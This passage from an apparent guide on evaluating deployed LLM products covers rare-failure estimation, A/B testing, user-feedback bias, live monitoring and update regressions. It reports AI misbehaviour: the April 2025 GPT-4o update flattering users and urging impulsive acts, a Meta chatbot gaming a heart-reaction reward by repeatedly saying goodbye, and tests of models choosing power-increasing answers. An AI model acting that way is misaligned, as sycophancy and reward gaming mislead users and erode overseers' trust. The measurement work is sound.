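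In a test closer to a product, the researchers generated 100,000 prompts that set up assistants for fields such as sales and medicine. They then forecast how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet was to choose a harmful multiple-choice answer, such as one that increased its own power. The average error was 0.06 orders of magnitude overall and 0.19 in the harder cases, where no measured prompt had made the harmful answer the more likely choice.

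The models in these tests, from the Claude 3 and 3.5 families, are now old. The method doesn't depend on them, but newer models' failures may be distributed differently. Jones and colleagues also forecast for at most a thousand times as many inputs as they had measured, and always drew both sets from the same source.

### Making failures common, then correcting for it

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) defines a general problem called low-probability estimation. Given a model M, a distribution D of inputs and a yes-or-no check C of the output, the task is to estimate the probability that C(M(x)) = 1 for an input x drawn from D, when that probability is too small to estimate by random sampling. For example, random sampling can't distinguish a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰, because it would almost certainly find no failures in either case.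 In the refund example, D describes the messages customers send, and C checks for a forbidden promise.

Wu and Hilton compared several methods on very small language models, with one, two or four layers. A "failure" was a particular next token, with a true rate between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They measured the true rates with more than four billion random inputs, but allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model. The best methods used importance sampling, which draws samples from a source where failures are more common and gives each failure a smaller weight to compensate:

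estimate = average of C × (probability under the original source / probability under the altered source)

Angell and colleagues kept the input fixed and altered the model, whereas Wu and Hilton altered the inputs. They compared the model's internal activations on safe and unsafe examples, then added the difference to its activations as it generated a reply, which made unsafe answers more likely. Suppose an altered copy of the refund assistant makes a forbidden promise in 100 of 500 replies, and the weights of those 100 replies average 1/200. The estimated rate for the original assistant is 100/500 × 1/200, or 0.1%. In 500 runs of the original, the team would probably have seen no forbidden promises.

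This method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. It also worked for flattery and made-up facts, which are closer to the failures of an ordinary product, though each test used only 20 leading questions. If the alteration is too strong, the copy produces failures that the original would almost never write, and the estimate becomes unreliable. The team also needs the model's weights, so it couldn't use this method on a model it reaches only through another company's servers.

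Angell and colleagues also used an LLM to reword each of 309 of the requests in 25 ways. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated chance of a harmful answer was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the riskiest rewording. An elicitation probability therefore describes one exact wording, and the refund team would learn little from measuring a single "typical" request for a late refund.

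### Approaching a failure in stages

Multilevel splitting turns a rare event into a series of more common ones. Suppose a grader scores each reply from 0 to 10 by how close it comes to making a forbidden promise. If 10% of replies score at least 4, 10% of those score at least 6, 10% of those score at least 8, and 10% of those score 10, the chance of a 10 is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. At each stage, the method discards the lower-scoring cases and makes varied copies of the rest, so the next stage starts closer to the failure. Multilevel splitting therefore needs a graded score, even if the team uses pass/fail for everything else.

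*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* applies this idea to models that a tester can observe only through their outputs. Its method, RARETRAP, uses a second model, called a surrogate, to define a population of prompts. A list of 200 random numbers determines which 40 tokens from the surrogate's vocabulary make up each prompt. RARETRAP sends 1,000 such prompts to the model under test and keeps the 100 with the most severe responses. It then slightly changes the numbers behind those 100 prompts to get 900 more, and repeats the process.

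One test estimated how often Claude Sonnet 4.6, with its reasoning effort set to high, would write at least 20,000 tokens. The cutoff for the top 10% of responses was 878 tokens in the first group, 1,719 in the second and 8,118 in the third. In the fourth group, 33.5% of responses reached 20,000 tokens. The estimate was therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. RARETRAP used 3,700 prompts for this, while the same number of random prompts would have produced about one such response.

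The method agreed with random sampling in the four cases the researchers compared, but they make no claim about its accuracy for much rarer failures. A larger problem for the refund team is that the 40 tokens need not form a sentence a customer might write. Changing the surrogate changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. For example, one Nemotron model wrote at least 20,000 tokens for 54.5% of prompts with one surrogate and 0.93% with another. The paper says its figures are not "estimates of deployment prevalence". They are more useful for comparing models on the same prompts.

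*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies splitting to partly written replies. The method pauses the model at intervals, copies drafts that seem to be heading for a failure and drops some of the others. It then adjusts the weights of the remaining drafts so that the estimate is correct on average, even if it chooses poorly which drafts to copy or drop.

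Because all the text comes from the original model, the team can reuse the samples if it changes its definition of failure. Liu and colleagues tested this by lowering the score at which a story counted as toxic, which raised the true rate from about 4 to 29 in 100,000. Two older methods, which had concentrated on the original definition, gave estimates about 60% too low, while the new method's were off by 1% to 14%. The refund team would face a similar change of definition if its reviewers started counting near-promises.

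However, the best versions were only about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling for a failure with a rate of about 1 in 80,000. A version guided only by the toxicity score was less efficient than ordinary sampling, probably because the score is not very informative when a story has barely begun.

### Whether a low guess is worse than a high one

To compare estimation methods, researchers need to decide how bad each error is. If r is the true rate and g is the estimate, Wu and Hilton used this loss:

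loss = r/g − ln(r/g) − 1

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, while one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss. Importance sampling often returned zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's estimates using the known true rates, which a team with a real product wouldn't have.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a loss that stays finite at zero:

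loss = ∫ (t − r)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = r to t = g

The small constant ε prevents the infinite loss, and a higher α penalizes underestimates more. At α = 1.5, errors in either direction count about equally.

They also built a splitting method that works on a model's internal activations, and tested it on Wu and Hilton's small models. It beat or tied every earlier method when underestimates and overestimates counted equally. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, an older method did best because it tends to overestimate. The refund team might prefer that method before a release, since underestimating how often the model makes forbidden promises could do more harm than some unnecessary checks. But both methods have been tested only on single tokens and random sequences of independent tokens, and Parulekar and Liu warn against treating their estimates as guarantees.

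### When the assumptions fail

All of these estimates apply to a particular population of inputs. Jones and colleagues assume the measured inputs come from the same population as future ones. Recorded conversations, like those used in a deployment simulation, are a good source of inputs until the retailer changes its policy or customers start using a new trick.

The methods also need a reliable automatic check, because nobody can read millions of replies. The refund team's judge wrongly flags 1% of good replies, so every message would seem to have an elicitation probability of at least about 1%, as high as that of the riskiest message in the earlier example. The ten highest scores might mostly belong to messages whose good replies the judge often flags by mistake. RARETRAP's tests avoided this problem by studying length and repetition, which ordinary code can measure.

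The most serious problem is a failure that depends on a condition missing from the sample. Suppose the assistant always makes a forbidden promise when an order spans two versions of the policy, which happens in 1 of every 10,000 conversations. A random sample of 1,000 conversations has a 90% chance of containing no such order. Suppose that in a sample without one, the tenth-riskiest message has an elicitation probability of 1 in a million and the riskiest has 1 in 100,000. Extending the line through these points gives a probability of about 1 in 3,000 for the worst message of the day. The estimate from the whole sample is then less than one forbidden promise a week, when the assistant actually makes ten a day.

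Rerunning the same messages wouldn't help, and the team would get no warning even if the line were perfectly straight. The sample contains no orders spanning two policies, so by the rule of three, they could still make up as much as about 0.3% of conversations, or 300 a day.

Splitting can also miss a failure like this one. It relies on some cases coming closer to the failure than others, but a reply about an ordinary order may give no sign that a different order would cause the failure. Wu and Hilton describe an extreme case, a model that outputs a cryptographic hash (a scrambled code) of its input. Finding an input that produces a chosen code is practically impossible, but calculating how often that code would appear is easy if the outputs are treated as random. Wu and Hilton want methods that can similarly estimate a rate without first finding an example. Their attempt, which extrapolates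 from the model's internal activations, did worse than importance sampling.

### How far the methods are from ordinary products

None of these experiments estimated the failure rate of a complete product with its own retrieval, tools and customers. Angell and colleagues tested single replies from models that don't reason before answering. They explain how to extend their method to longer conversations, but the extension requires a model of how users respond. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) applies the forecasting method of Jones and colleagues to a small set of tasks to predict the worst risk score in a larger set, but the larger set only simulates deployment.

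The methods can still help a team that doesn't trust the estimates they produce. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) separates estimating how often rare events happen from exploring what they look like. Splitting does some of both, since its last stage produces a set of severe cases that a team can read and turn into regression tests.

The refund team can also use elicitation probabilities without making a forecast. When a complaint leads to a trace with a forbidden promise, the team can rerun the conversation 100 times with the same order record and policy. If the assistant makes the promise in 60 runs, something in the conversation probably triggers it, and the team can look for the trigger. If the promise never appears again, it may have been a rare accident, and fixing that conversation alone would prevent very few of the ten promises a day.

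## Measuring benefit and harm in live use

Offline tests can show that a new version of the refund assistant follows the policy more often, but not whether customers get their problems solved sooner, because that depends on what customers do after reading the reply. To measure that, the team has to compare versions while customers use them.

### How an A/B test works

Suppose the team rewrites the prompt and wants to know whether more customers now settle their request without contacting support again. If it switched everyone to the new prompt and compared this week with last week, a sale or a courier strike could explain any difference. An A/B test runs both prompts at the same time and assigns customers to them at random. Both groups then contain a similar mix of patient and impatient customers, so a difference too large to be due to chance probably comes from the change in prompt.

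The team should assign each customer to one version, rather than assigning each conversation separately. If a customer got the old version on Monday and the new one on Wednesday, nobody could tell which led to Friday's complaint. The team should also count every customer in their assigned group, including those who gave up and phoned instead. Otherwise, driving away the angriest customers would make a version look better.

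*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), by teams at Microsoft, describes such tests for a feature that suggests edits as programmers type. For each experiment, the teams drew a small random share of eligible users and split it equally between versions. They chose target metrics in advance, along with guardrail metrics, which a new version must not make worse. They also checked that each version got its intended share of users, since a shortfall can mean that something other than chance affected who ended up in each group. Most experiments ran for at least a week to cover both weekdays and weekends.

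The teams used several metrics because a gain on one can hide a loss on another. Showing more suggestions may increase the number that users accept but also interrupt them more. The teams therefore also counted dismissed suggestions and measured how much of the accepted text users had kept 30 seconds and five minutes later.

More metrics also mean more false alarms. With 11 unrelated metrics and a 5% threshold, two identical versions have a 43% chance of differing "significantly" on at least one. One of the Copilot teams' main results, a 10% drop in dismissed suggestions, was no longer significant after a correction for the number of metrics.

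A guardrail metric may have worsened even if it shows no significant change. If the 95% interval for the change in settled requests runs from −3 to +2 percentage points, the new version could still be three points worse. The Copilot teams delayed releases when the results were too uncertain to rule out a regression.

An A/B test measures the whole feature, including parts unrelated to the model. The teams reduced dismissed suggestions by 22% without changing the model, by preventing ignored suggestions from reappearing.

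### When the outcome differs from the benefit

A week-long test can only measure outcomes that appear within a week. It would miss most complaints about forbidden promises, which arrive weeks later. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) points out that organizations usually care about long-term results, which are hard to predict from short-term ones. It adds that using LLMs in place of human participants makes this harder, because the simulated clicks must first match real ones.

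The same behavior can also mean opposite things in different products. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier for a Meta assistant to predict whether a user would return within six hours, which they treated as a sign of engagement. In a customer-service experiment at Alibaba, researchers treated a customer's return about the same issue within three days as a sign that it was unresolved. The refund team would reward conversations that left customers with more to ask if it copied Meta's measure.

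Time spent is similarly ambiguous. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes AI characters that people chat with for entertainment on Meta's apps. Seven of eight new models increased engagement in week-long A/B tests. Higher engagement is a sensible goal for entertainment, but a long conversation about a refund often means something has gone wrong.

Votes can mislead too. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a Meta chatbot to earn more "Love" reactions, the hearts that users can attach to messages. In a live test, the most strongly trained version received 28% more hearts. But people often leave a heart as they say goodbye, and the share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%. The chatbot also asked about half as many follow-up questions and sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who hadn't finished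 talking.

The researchers also found that users rarely reward refusals, even appropriate ones. The refund assistant has to refuse many requests, including the one for the boots, so choosing versions by hearts would favor those that grant refunds they should refuse. Tracking repeat contacts within three days and complaints over the next two months would be slower but safer.

### Why most A/B tests can't compare rare harms

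An A/B test can be large enough to measure an average but far too small to compare rates of rare failures. The table uses the same formula as the offline comparisons of two versions, with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the change. It assumes 100,000 conversations a day and a grader that makes no mistakes.

| Change to detect | Conversations per version | Time with 50% of traffic on each | Time with 1% on each |
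|---|---|---|---|
| Settled requests fall from 80% to 79% | 25,600 | 12 hours | 26 days |
| Forbidden promises double | 235,000 | 5 days | 8 months |
| Forbidden promises rise by half | 784,000 | 16 days | 2 years |
| Forbidden promises rise by a fifth | 4.3 million | 3 months | 12 years |

Suppose the team runs the test only long enough to detect the change in settled requests. If the new version makes forbidden promises twice as often as the old one, the team can expect about five from the new version and two or three from the old. The new version still has a 23% chance of making no more of them than the old one, and so of looking at least as safe.

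A full week with half the customers on each version would give 350,000 conversations per version, enough to detect a doubling. But someone would have to separate the promises from the LLM judge's roughly 7,000 false alarms. A company with 200 conversations a day would need more than six years to collect enough.

Han and colleagues' test shows how much traffic it takes to measure even a more common event. About 0.1% of messages received a heart, ten times the rate of forbidden promises. With a million prompts per version, a milder form of the training raised that rate by 9.7%, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 19%. The calculation treated every prompt as independent, but the researchers had assigned users to versions, and each user may send many prompts. If this raised the variance by only 20% (a design effect of 1.2), the 9.7% increase would no longer be statistically significant.

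Li and colleagues report that each engagement test at Meta takes seven days and competes with others for traffic, so most ideas are never tested this way. They built an offline score to choose which ideas to test. The score never predicted a significant change in the wrong direction on 113 comparisons from eight later experiments. However, it predicts engagement, so it misses any benefit or harm that engagement doesn't reflect.

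### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days, although the update had done well in A/B tests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as sycophantic, with responses that not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

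The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory and fresher data. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes to the reward signals used in training. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI also noted that votes can favor agreeable answers.

Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evals of the model generally looked good, but none of the evals it used to decide on launches tracked sycophancy, even though its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. In small A/B tests, users seemed to like the new model. OpenAI also has expert testers talk with each model before release. Some of them said that this model's behavior "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but the testers did not explicitly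 flag sycophancy.

Testers were uneasy about an OpenAI update that had good metrics. OpenAI launched it because the users who had tried it responded well, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Over the weekend staff watched early usage, internal signals and user feedback, and by Sunday they could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new problems.

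A larger A/B test would probably not have helped. Sycophancy wasn't rare, but the test didn't measure it. OpenAI's A/B tests measure votes, among other things, and the company had just trained the model partly on votes, so the votes in the test could show only that the training had worked.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues in his newsletter that with so many measurable signals, it is easy to think they cover everything and to give too little weight to what nobody has measured (*Sycophancy and the art of the model*, 2025). The case doesn't prove that testers should be able to veto an update on a hunch, though, because OpenAI doesn't say how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine.

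OpenAI announced that behavior problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can now block a launch even if the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. The company said it would add sycophancy evals to its launch process, give hands-on testing more weight, and let volunteers try some updates early. It also promised to announce even subtle updates, explain their known limitations, and give long-term satisfaction more weight when it uses feedback.

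If a specialist reads 50 conversations and says the new version sounds too eager to please, the refund team can test that impression by having simulated customers argue with both versions and counting how often each version gives in.

### Evidence that assistants help support staff

Some of the strongest evidence of benefit comes from tools that suggest replies to human support agents. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 agents supporting customers of a large business-software company. The tool was built on GPT-3, and agents could edit or ignore its suggestions. The company introduced it in stages, which let the researchers compare agents who had the tool with those who didn't yet have it.

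Access to the tool raised the number of issues agents resolved per hour by 15% on average. Less skilled and less experienced agents improved by 30%, while the most skilled worked slightly faster but the quality of their work fell slightly. A staged introduction gives weaker evidence than random assignment, because the first agents to get a tool may differ from the rest. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that when the tool was down, agents were still more productive than they had been before getting it, which suggests they had learned from it.

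*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a four-week experiment in early 2024 with 5,940 fairly new customer service agents who handled refunds, exchanges and similar requests on Alibaba's Taobao marketplace. Alibaba randomly assigned about half of them a tool that suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution.

| Outcome | Effect of access to the tool |
|---|---|
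| Time to identify the issue | 7.9% shorter |
| Length of the chat | 1.1% shorter |
| Customer rating, from 1 to 5 | 0.042 points higher |
| Ratings of 1 or 2 | 1.2 percentage points fewer |
| Customer returns with the same issue within three days | No significant change |

Customers liked the conversations slightly more, but their problems were apparently no more likely to stay solved. Alibaba might have concluded that the tool solved more problems if it had measured only ratings, and it would have missed the faster service by measuring only repeat contacts.

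Agents used the tool's suggestions in about a fifth of chats. Comparing those chats with the rest would have been misleading, because agents who already had lower ratings tended to use the tool more. The researchers instead compared everyone who had access with everyone who didn't. They then used the difference in usage between the two groups to estimate the effect of using the tool, which was about four times the effect of having access.

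The averages also hid worse results among the top fifth of agents by earlier ratings. For these agents, the tool lowered ratings and increased repeat contacts. They spent longer away from each chat while handling others, so the tool may have disrupted how they worked.

In both studies a person chose what to send. The refund assistant replies directly, so its team can't assume the same balance of benefit and harm. The models in both studies are also old now.

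### Feeling faster and being faster

People can be wrong about whether a tool helps them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI tools. The developers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards believed it had reduced it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer.

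A second METR study (2026), begun in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, produced different estimates of AI's effect on speed. Ten developers from the first study took an estimated 18% less time with AI, though the interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considers these figures unreliable, and probably too low. Many developers didn't want to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. The first trial had some of this selection too. A participant's post, *I was one of the developers in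 the @METR_Evals study*, describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

METR believes that AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026, but that doesn't make developers' own estimates reliable. In a later survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question's wording. The two can differ partly because people use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped, such as an attractive dashboard that their project hardly needs. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier result, reported the smallest gains in value.

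The refund team has the same problem if it asks customers whether the assistant saved them time. It would do better to measure how long each request took to settle, from the first message to the refund or final refusal.

### Who leaves feedback

Most users give no feedback. Customers in the Alibaba experiment were invited to rate their chats and rated about 15% of them, while only about 0.1% of messages to Meta's chatbot received a heart. The users who respond aren't a random sample, because delighted or angry users have more reason to respond.

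*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a deployed product whose user feedback suggested that 34% of its answers were satisfactory, when the corrected figure was 83%. This gap would arise if dissatisfied users were about nine times as likely to respond as satisfied users.

Morandi and Viswanathan try to correct for this by grouping conversations by topic and weighting each topic by its share of real use. That isn't enough if unhappy users are also more likely to respond within a topic. In simulations, the simple average was off by 25 to 43 percentage points, and their best method by 4 to 13. But that method requires a good guess about how much more often unhappy users respond. They suggest basing the guess on the ratio of thumbs-down to thumbs-up votes, but that ratio also depends on how good the answers are. Having people grade a random sample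 of conversations avoids the guess.

A change in who responds can also look like a change in quality. Suppose 90% of 100,000 customers are satisfied, and 1% of the satisfied and 5% of the dissatisfied vote. The assistant gets 900 thumbs-up and 500 thumbs-down, so 64% of votes are positive. Then a designer moves the buttons to a thank-you message that mostly satisfied customers see, and 3% of the satisfied customers vote. The assistant now gets 2,700 thumbs-up and 500 thumbs-down, so 84% of votes are positive, although it is no better. In an A/B test, the team should therefore check that customers vote at similar rates on both versions, as Ni and colleagues did with their ratings.

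Users also can't report failures they don't notice. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used an LLM to examine 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from the public WildChat collection. The LLM found a failure in 63% of them. In 79% of those, the user gave no clear sign of a problem, and the failure was plainly visible in only 12%. Users sometimes accepted a confident wrong answer, and often they just left.

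Those shares depend on the data and on a broad definition of failure. In most of the conversations, the user sent only one message, so they had no chance to object. Among longer conversations, about half of the failures were invisible. Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the single messages. The failure rate fell from 42% to under 10%. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but hardly any could have been visible because no user saw the new answers. Customers, though, clearly can't recognize a forbidden promise at first.

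Feedback is still useful for finding and fixing problems. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) reports that models resolved 9% to 32% more cases when they could use feedback from users. LLM judges often preferred the answers written without that feedback, so judges can't simply replace user feedback.

### Watching live conversations

The assistant can get worse after an A/B test ends, so teams also monitor live use. Ordinary code takes little compute, so it can check every conversation. For the refund assistant, it could flag failed tool calls, searches that return no policy, and replies that mention a refund when the order system shows the customer isn't eligible. An LLM judge can check for forbidden promises that are harder to spot. People then read the flagged conversations and a random sample of the rest.

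The team can set an alert for counts higher than chance would explain. Suppose reviewers normally confirm nine forbidden promises a day. Even if nothing changes, the daily count will often be anywhere from six to twelve. An alert set at 18 will go off by chance about twice a year. If the failure rate doubles, the alert has about a 53% chance of going off each day, so the team will probably know within two or three days. If the rate rises by only a fifth, the alert will take about five weeks on average to go off. The team would detect small increases sooner by using a weekly total.

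Separate alerts for each language, product or customer type can catch problems that don't show up in the total, but they also add false alarms. If each of fifty alerts gave a false alarm once every 200 days on average, the team would get one about every four days. The team also needs to track the number of conversations, because a holiday rush could double the number of forbidden promises the AI makes without changing the rate per conversation.

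Other alerts track what customers ask about. Morandi and Viswanathan propose three: one for a change in the mix of topics, one for a change in quality within a topic, and one for a growing share of conversations that fit no known topic. The third might reveal a new trick for getting refunds. They suggest thresholds but haven't yet measured how often the alerts would be right on live traffic.

Some evidence comes from outside the conversation, such as complaints, payment disputes and support tickets, which Zhang and Esposito used to check their reviewers' scores. The team can match these to traces by order number only if it still has the traces. If the retailer deletes conversations after 30 days to protect customers' privacy and a complaint arrives on day 40, the team can't see what the assistant promised.

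As a compromise, the retailer can delete each conversation on schedule but keep a short record of the software version, the policy in force, the judge's verdict and any amount the assistant mentioned. It can also limit who reads full conversations and remove personal details first, as long as reviewers can still judge the reply. Nie and colleagues filter conversations with the Meta characters for privacy and safety before using them to improve the models.

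## How changes to a working feature cause failures that tests miss

Monitoring can show that the refund assistant has got worse, but not why. Often something the assistant depends on has changed, and the team may not have made the change.

### What can change

| What changes | How it could cause a forbidden promise |
|---|---|
| Model version | The new model gives in more easily when a customer argues |
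| Prompt | A new line asking for shorter replies makes the assistant leave out the conditions on a refund |
| Retrieved data | The search starts returning a holiday policy that has expired |
| Tools and code | The order system starts writing March 4 as 04/03, which the assistant reads as April 3 |
| Settings | The assistant gets less time to reason and skips the date calculation |
| Serving hardware and software | A fault on some servers corrupts a few words of the reply |
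| Users | More people return gifts, and the order record doesn't show when the recipient got them |

The date format alone would get the boots refunded. If they arrived on March 4 and the customer writes on April 13, 40 days have passed, but the assistant reads the arrival date as April 3 and counts ten.

A team that rents its model from another company may not hear about changes to it. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints, which are connections through which a company serves a particular model. Every hour for more than four months, they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the first token of the reply. They found 37 suspected changes, or about 0.9 a year per endpoint. Almost all of these were in models with public weights, and none were in OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Two of the companies they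 asked didn't reply, and two declined to give details. The method can't distinguish a new model from new server software, or show whether the answers got worse.

Changing the hardware or batch size can affect accuracy even when the model stays the same. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports tests on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size, with models always picking the most likely token. One small reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics exam had a standard deviation of up to 9% across the combinations. The variation almost disappeared when the model used 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers. *IsoMoE* (2026) cites a figure showing that preventing batch-size effects can reduce the amount of text a server generates in a given time by up to 52%.

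### Why an improvement can make some answers worse

Suppose a new model cuts unclear explanations from 5% of refund conversations to 4%, but increases forbidden promises from 10 to 50 a day. Customers get 1,000 fewer unclear explanations a day, so the overall pass rate rises by almost a full point, but the 40 extra promises cost the retailer $8,000 a day.

Model updates often fix some answers and break others. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) examined five updates to fairly small open models, each of which raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 percentage points. On one set of programming problems, the older versions solved 43 to 125 problems, and each update broke 10 to 17 of those solutions. They tried to predict which answers would break, using signals such as the new model's confidence, but no signal worked across all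 tasks and updates. They also tried sending the tenth of requests that looked riskiest back to the old model. This helps only if it restores more correct answers than it loses, and it gave a clear gain in just one of the three cases they discuss.

An update can also change the form of an answer. In a small manual check of several Claude models, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that one wrote JavaScript instead of Python and another wrapped its output in extra data, which could break software that reads it. In one case, generated code passed every test one day and failed one test the next. The paper suggests that the servers may have changed without notice, but random token choice could also explain the difference.

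Prompt edits have similar effects. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, had an LLM rewrite a prompt for questions about American hearsay law. On 49 test questions, the number of correct answers fell only from 35 to 34, but the new prompt fixed eight answers and broke nine. Some changes like these may be noise, and running the old prompt twice would show how many answers change without an edit.

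The same prompt edit may help one task and harm another. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) added the same general rules to prompts for two small models. With the rules, Qwen 2.5 passed 22 of 30 data extraction cases, up from 4, but its passes on answering questions from supplied documents fell from 26 of 30 to 9. Llama 3's score on the document task rose from 19 to 22. Commey ran each case only once, and the document checks looked for citations and expected words, so a correct answer could fail.

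One reason is that teams adjust the parts of a feature to one another. If the old model refused too many refunds, the team may have told it to look for ways to help. A more lenient model could follow the same instruction and approve refunds it shouldn't. Instructions also conflict with one another. *From Tool to Teammate* (2026) describes AI agents that wrote prompts for labeling student conversations. One agent changed the priority order of its rules, which unintentionally altered the labels. Another shortened its prompt to save money, which made the output format unstable.

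### Anthropic's server bugs of August–September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs in the systems that run its Claude models.

The first bug began on August 5, when Anthropic's routing software started sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work among its servers sent many more requests to those servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Once a user had reached a wrong server, their later messages tended to go to the same one, so some people got many bad replies while most got none. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one misrouted message.

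The second bug came from a configuration error on August 25. Servers using one type of chip occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. A reply in English might include a Thai greeting, or code might have an obvious syntax error.

An earlier workaround had hidden the third bug. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its software sometimes dropped the most likely token at temperature zero, because parts of the calculation used different numerical precision and identified different tokens as most likely. Engineers added a workaround, then removed it on August 26, 2025, when they deployed what they thought was a proper fix. Removing it exposed a fault in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens, which returned completely wrong results with certain batch sizes and model configurations. Turning on debugging tools could change whether the fault appeared.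 Anthropic later replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation, which was slightly less efficient.

Anthropic's evals didn't capture the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. If a wrong token appears halfway through a calculation, the model may correct itself in the next sentence. A benchmark that grades only the final answer would then pass the reply, even though it looks strange to the user. Similarly, a correct refusal with a stray Thai word in it would pass the refund team's check for forbidden promises, and probably its check for clear explanations.

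The routing bug was also rare at first, affecting 0.8% of requests. Even if every misrouted request had failed, a benchmark score would have dropped by at most 0.8 points. A test that sends requests straight to a correctly configured server can't detect a routing error.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish their reports from normal variation and didn't open an investigation until late in the month. When complaints jumped on August 29, staff didn't immediately connect them with that day's routine change. Privacy controls protected users but made the bugs harder to reproduce, because they limited which conversations engineers could read, especially if users hadn't submitted them as feedback.

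By September 4 Anthropic had fixed the routing software and reversed the second bug's configuration error. It didn't reverse the third change for Claude Opus 3 until September 12, after noticing user reports that matched the bug. It never reproduced that bug on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there too as a precaution.

### The Claude Code changes of March–April 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a later wave of complaints to three changes in the product around the model:

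| Change | In effect | Who was affected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort | March 4 – April 7 | People who kept the default | Claude Code seemed less intelligent |
| Deleted reasoning | March 26 – April 10 | People who resumed a session after more than an hour | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices |
| Length limit | April 16 – April 20 | People using any of three Claude models | Worse code |

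The effort setting controls how much the model reasons before it answers. At high effort, Claude sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen, so Anthropic changed the default to medium. In Anthropic's evals, medium effort gave slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. Users could choose high effort again, but most kept the default, and Anthropic eventually decided it had made the wrong trade-off.

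InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that internal evals caught none of the three problems, but in this case they did show a loss, and Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind it. The loss was slight on average but might have been large on the hardest tasks, though Anthropic gives no breakdown.

The second change was meant to make it cheaper and faster to resume a session that had been idle for an hour. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation, so the model has a record of why it made each edit. Anthropic meant to delete the old reasoning once, but a bug deleted all but the latest block on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working, but with less and less record of why it was doing what it did.

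The code had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. A test that runs without a pause never triggers the bug. Staff also often used a different build from the public one. Two unrelated experiments also hid the bug. One, an internal experiment, involved message queuing. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so even staff who tested the public build missed it. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

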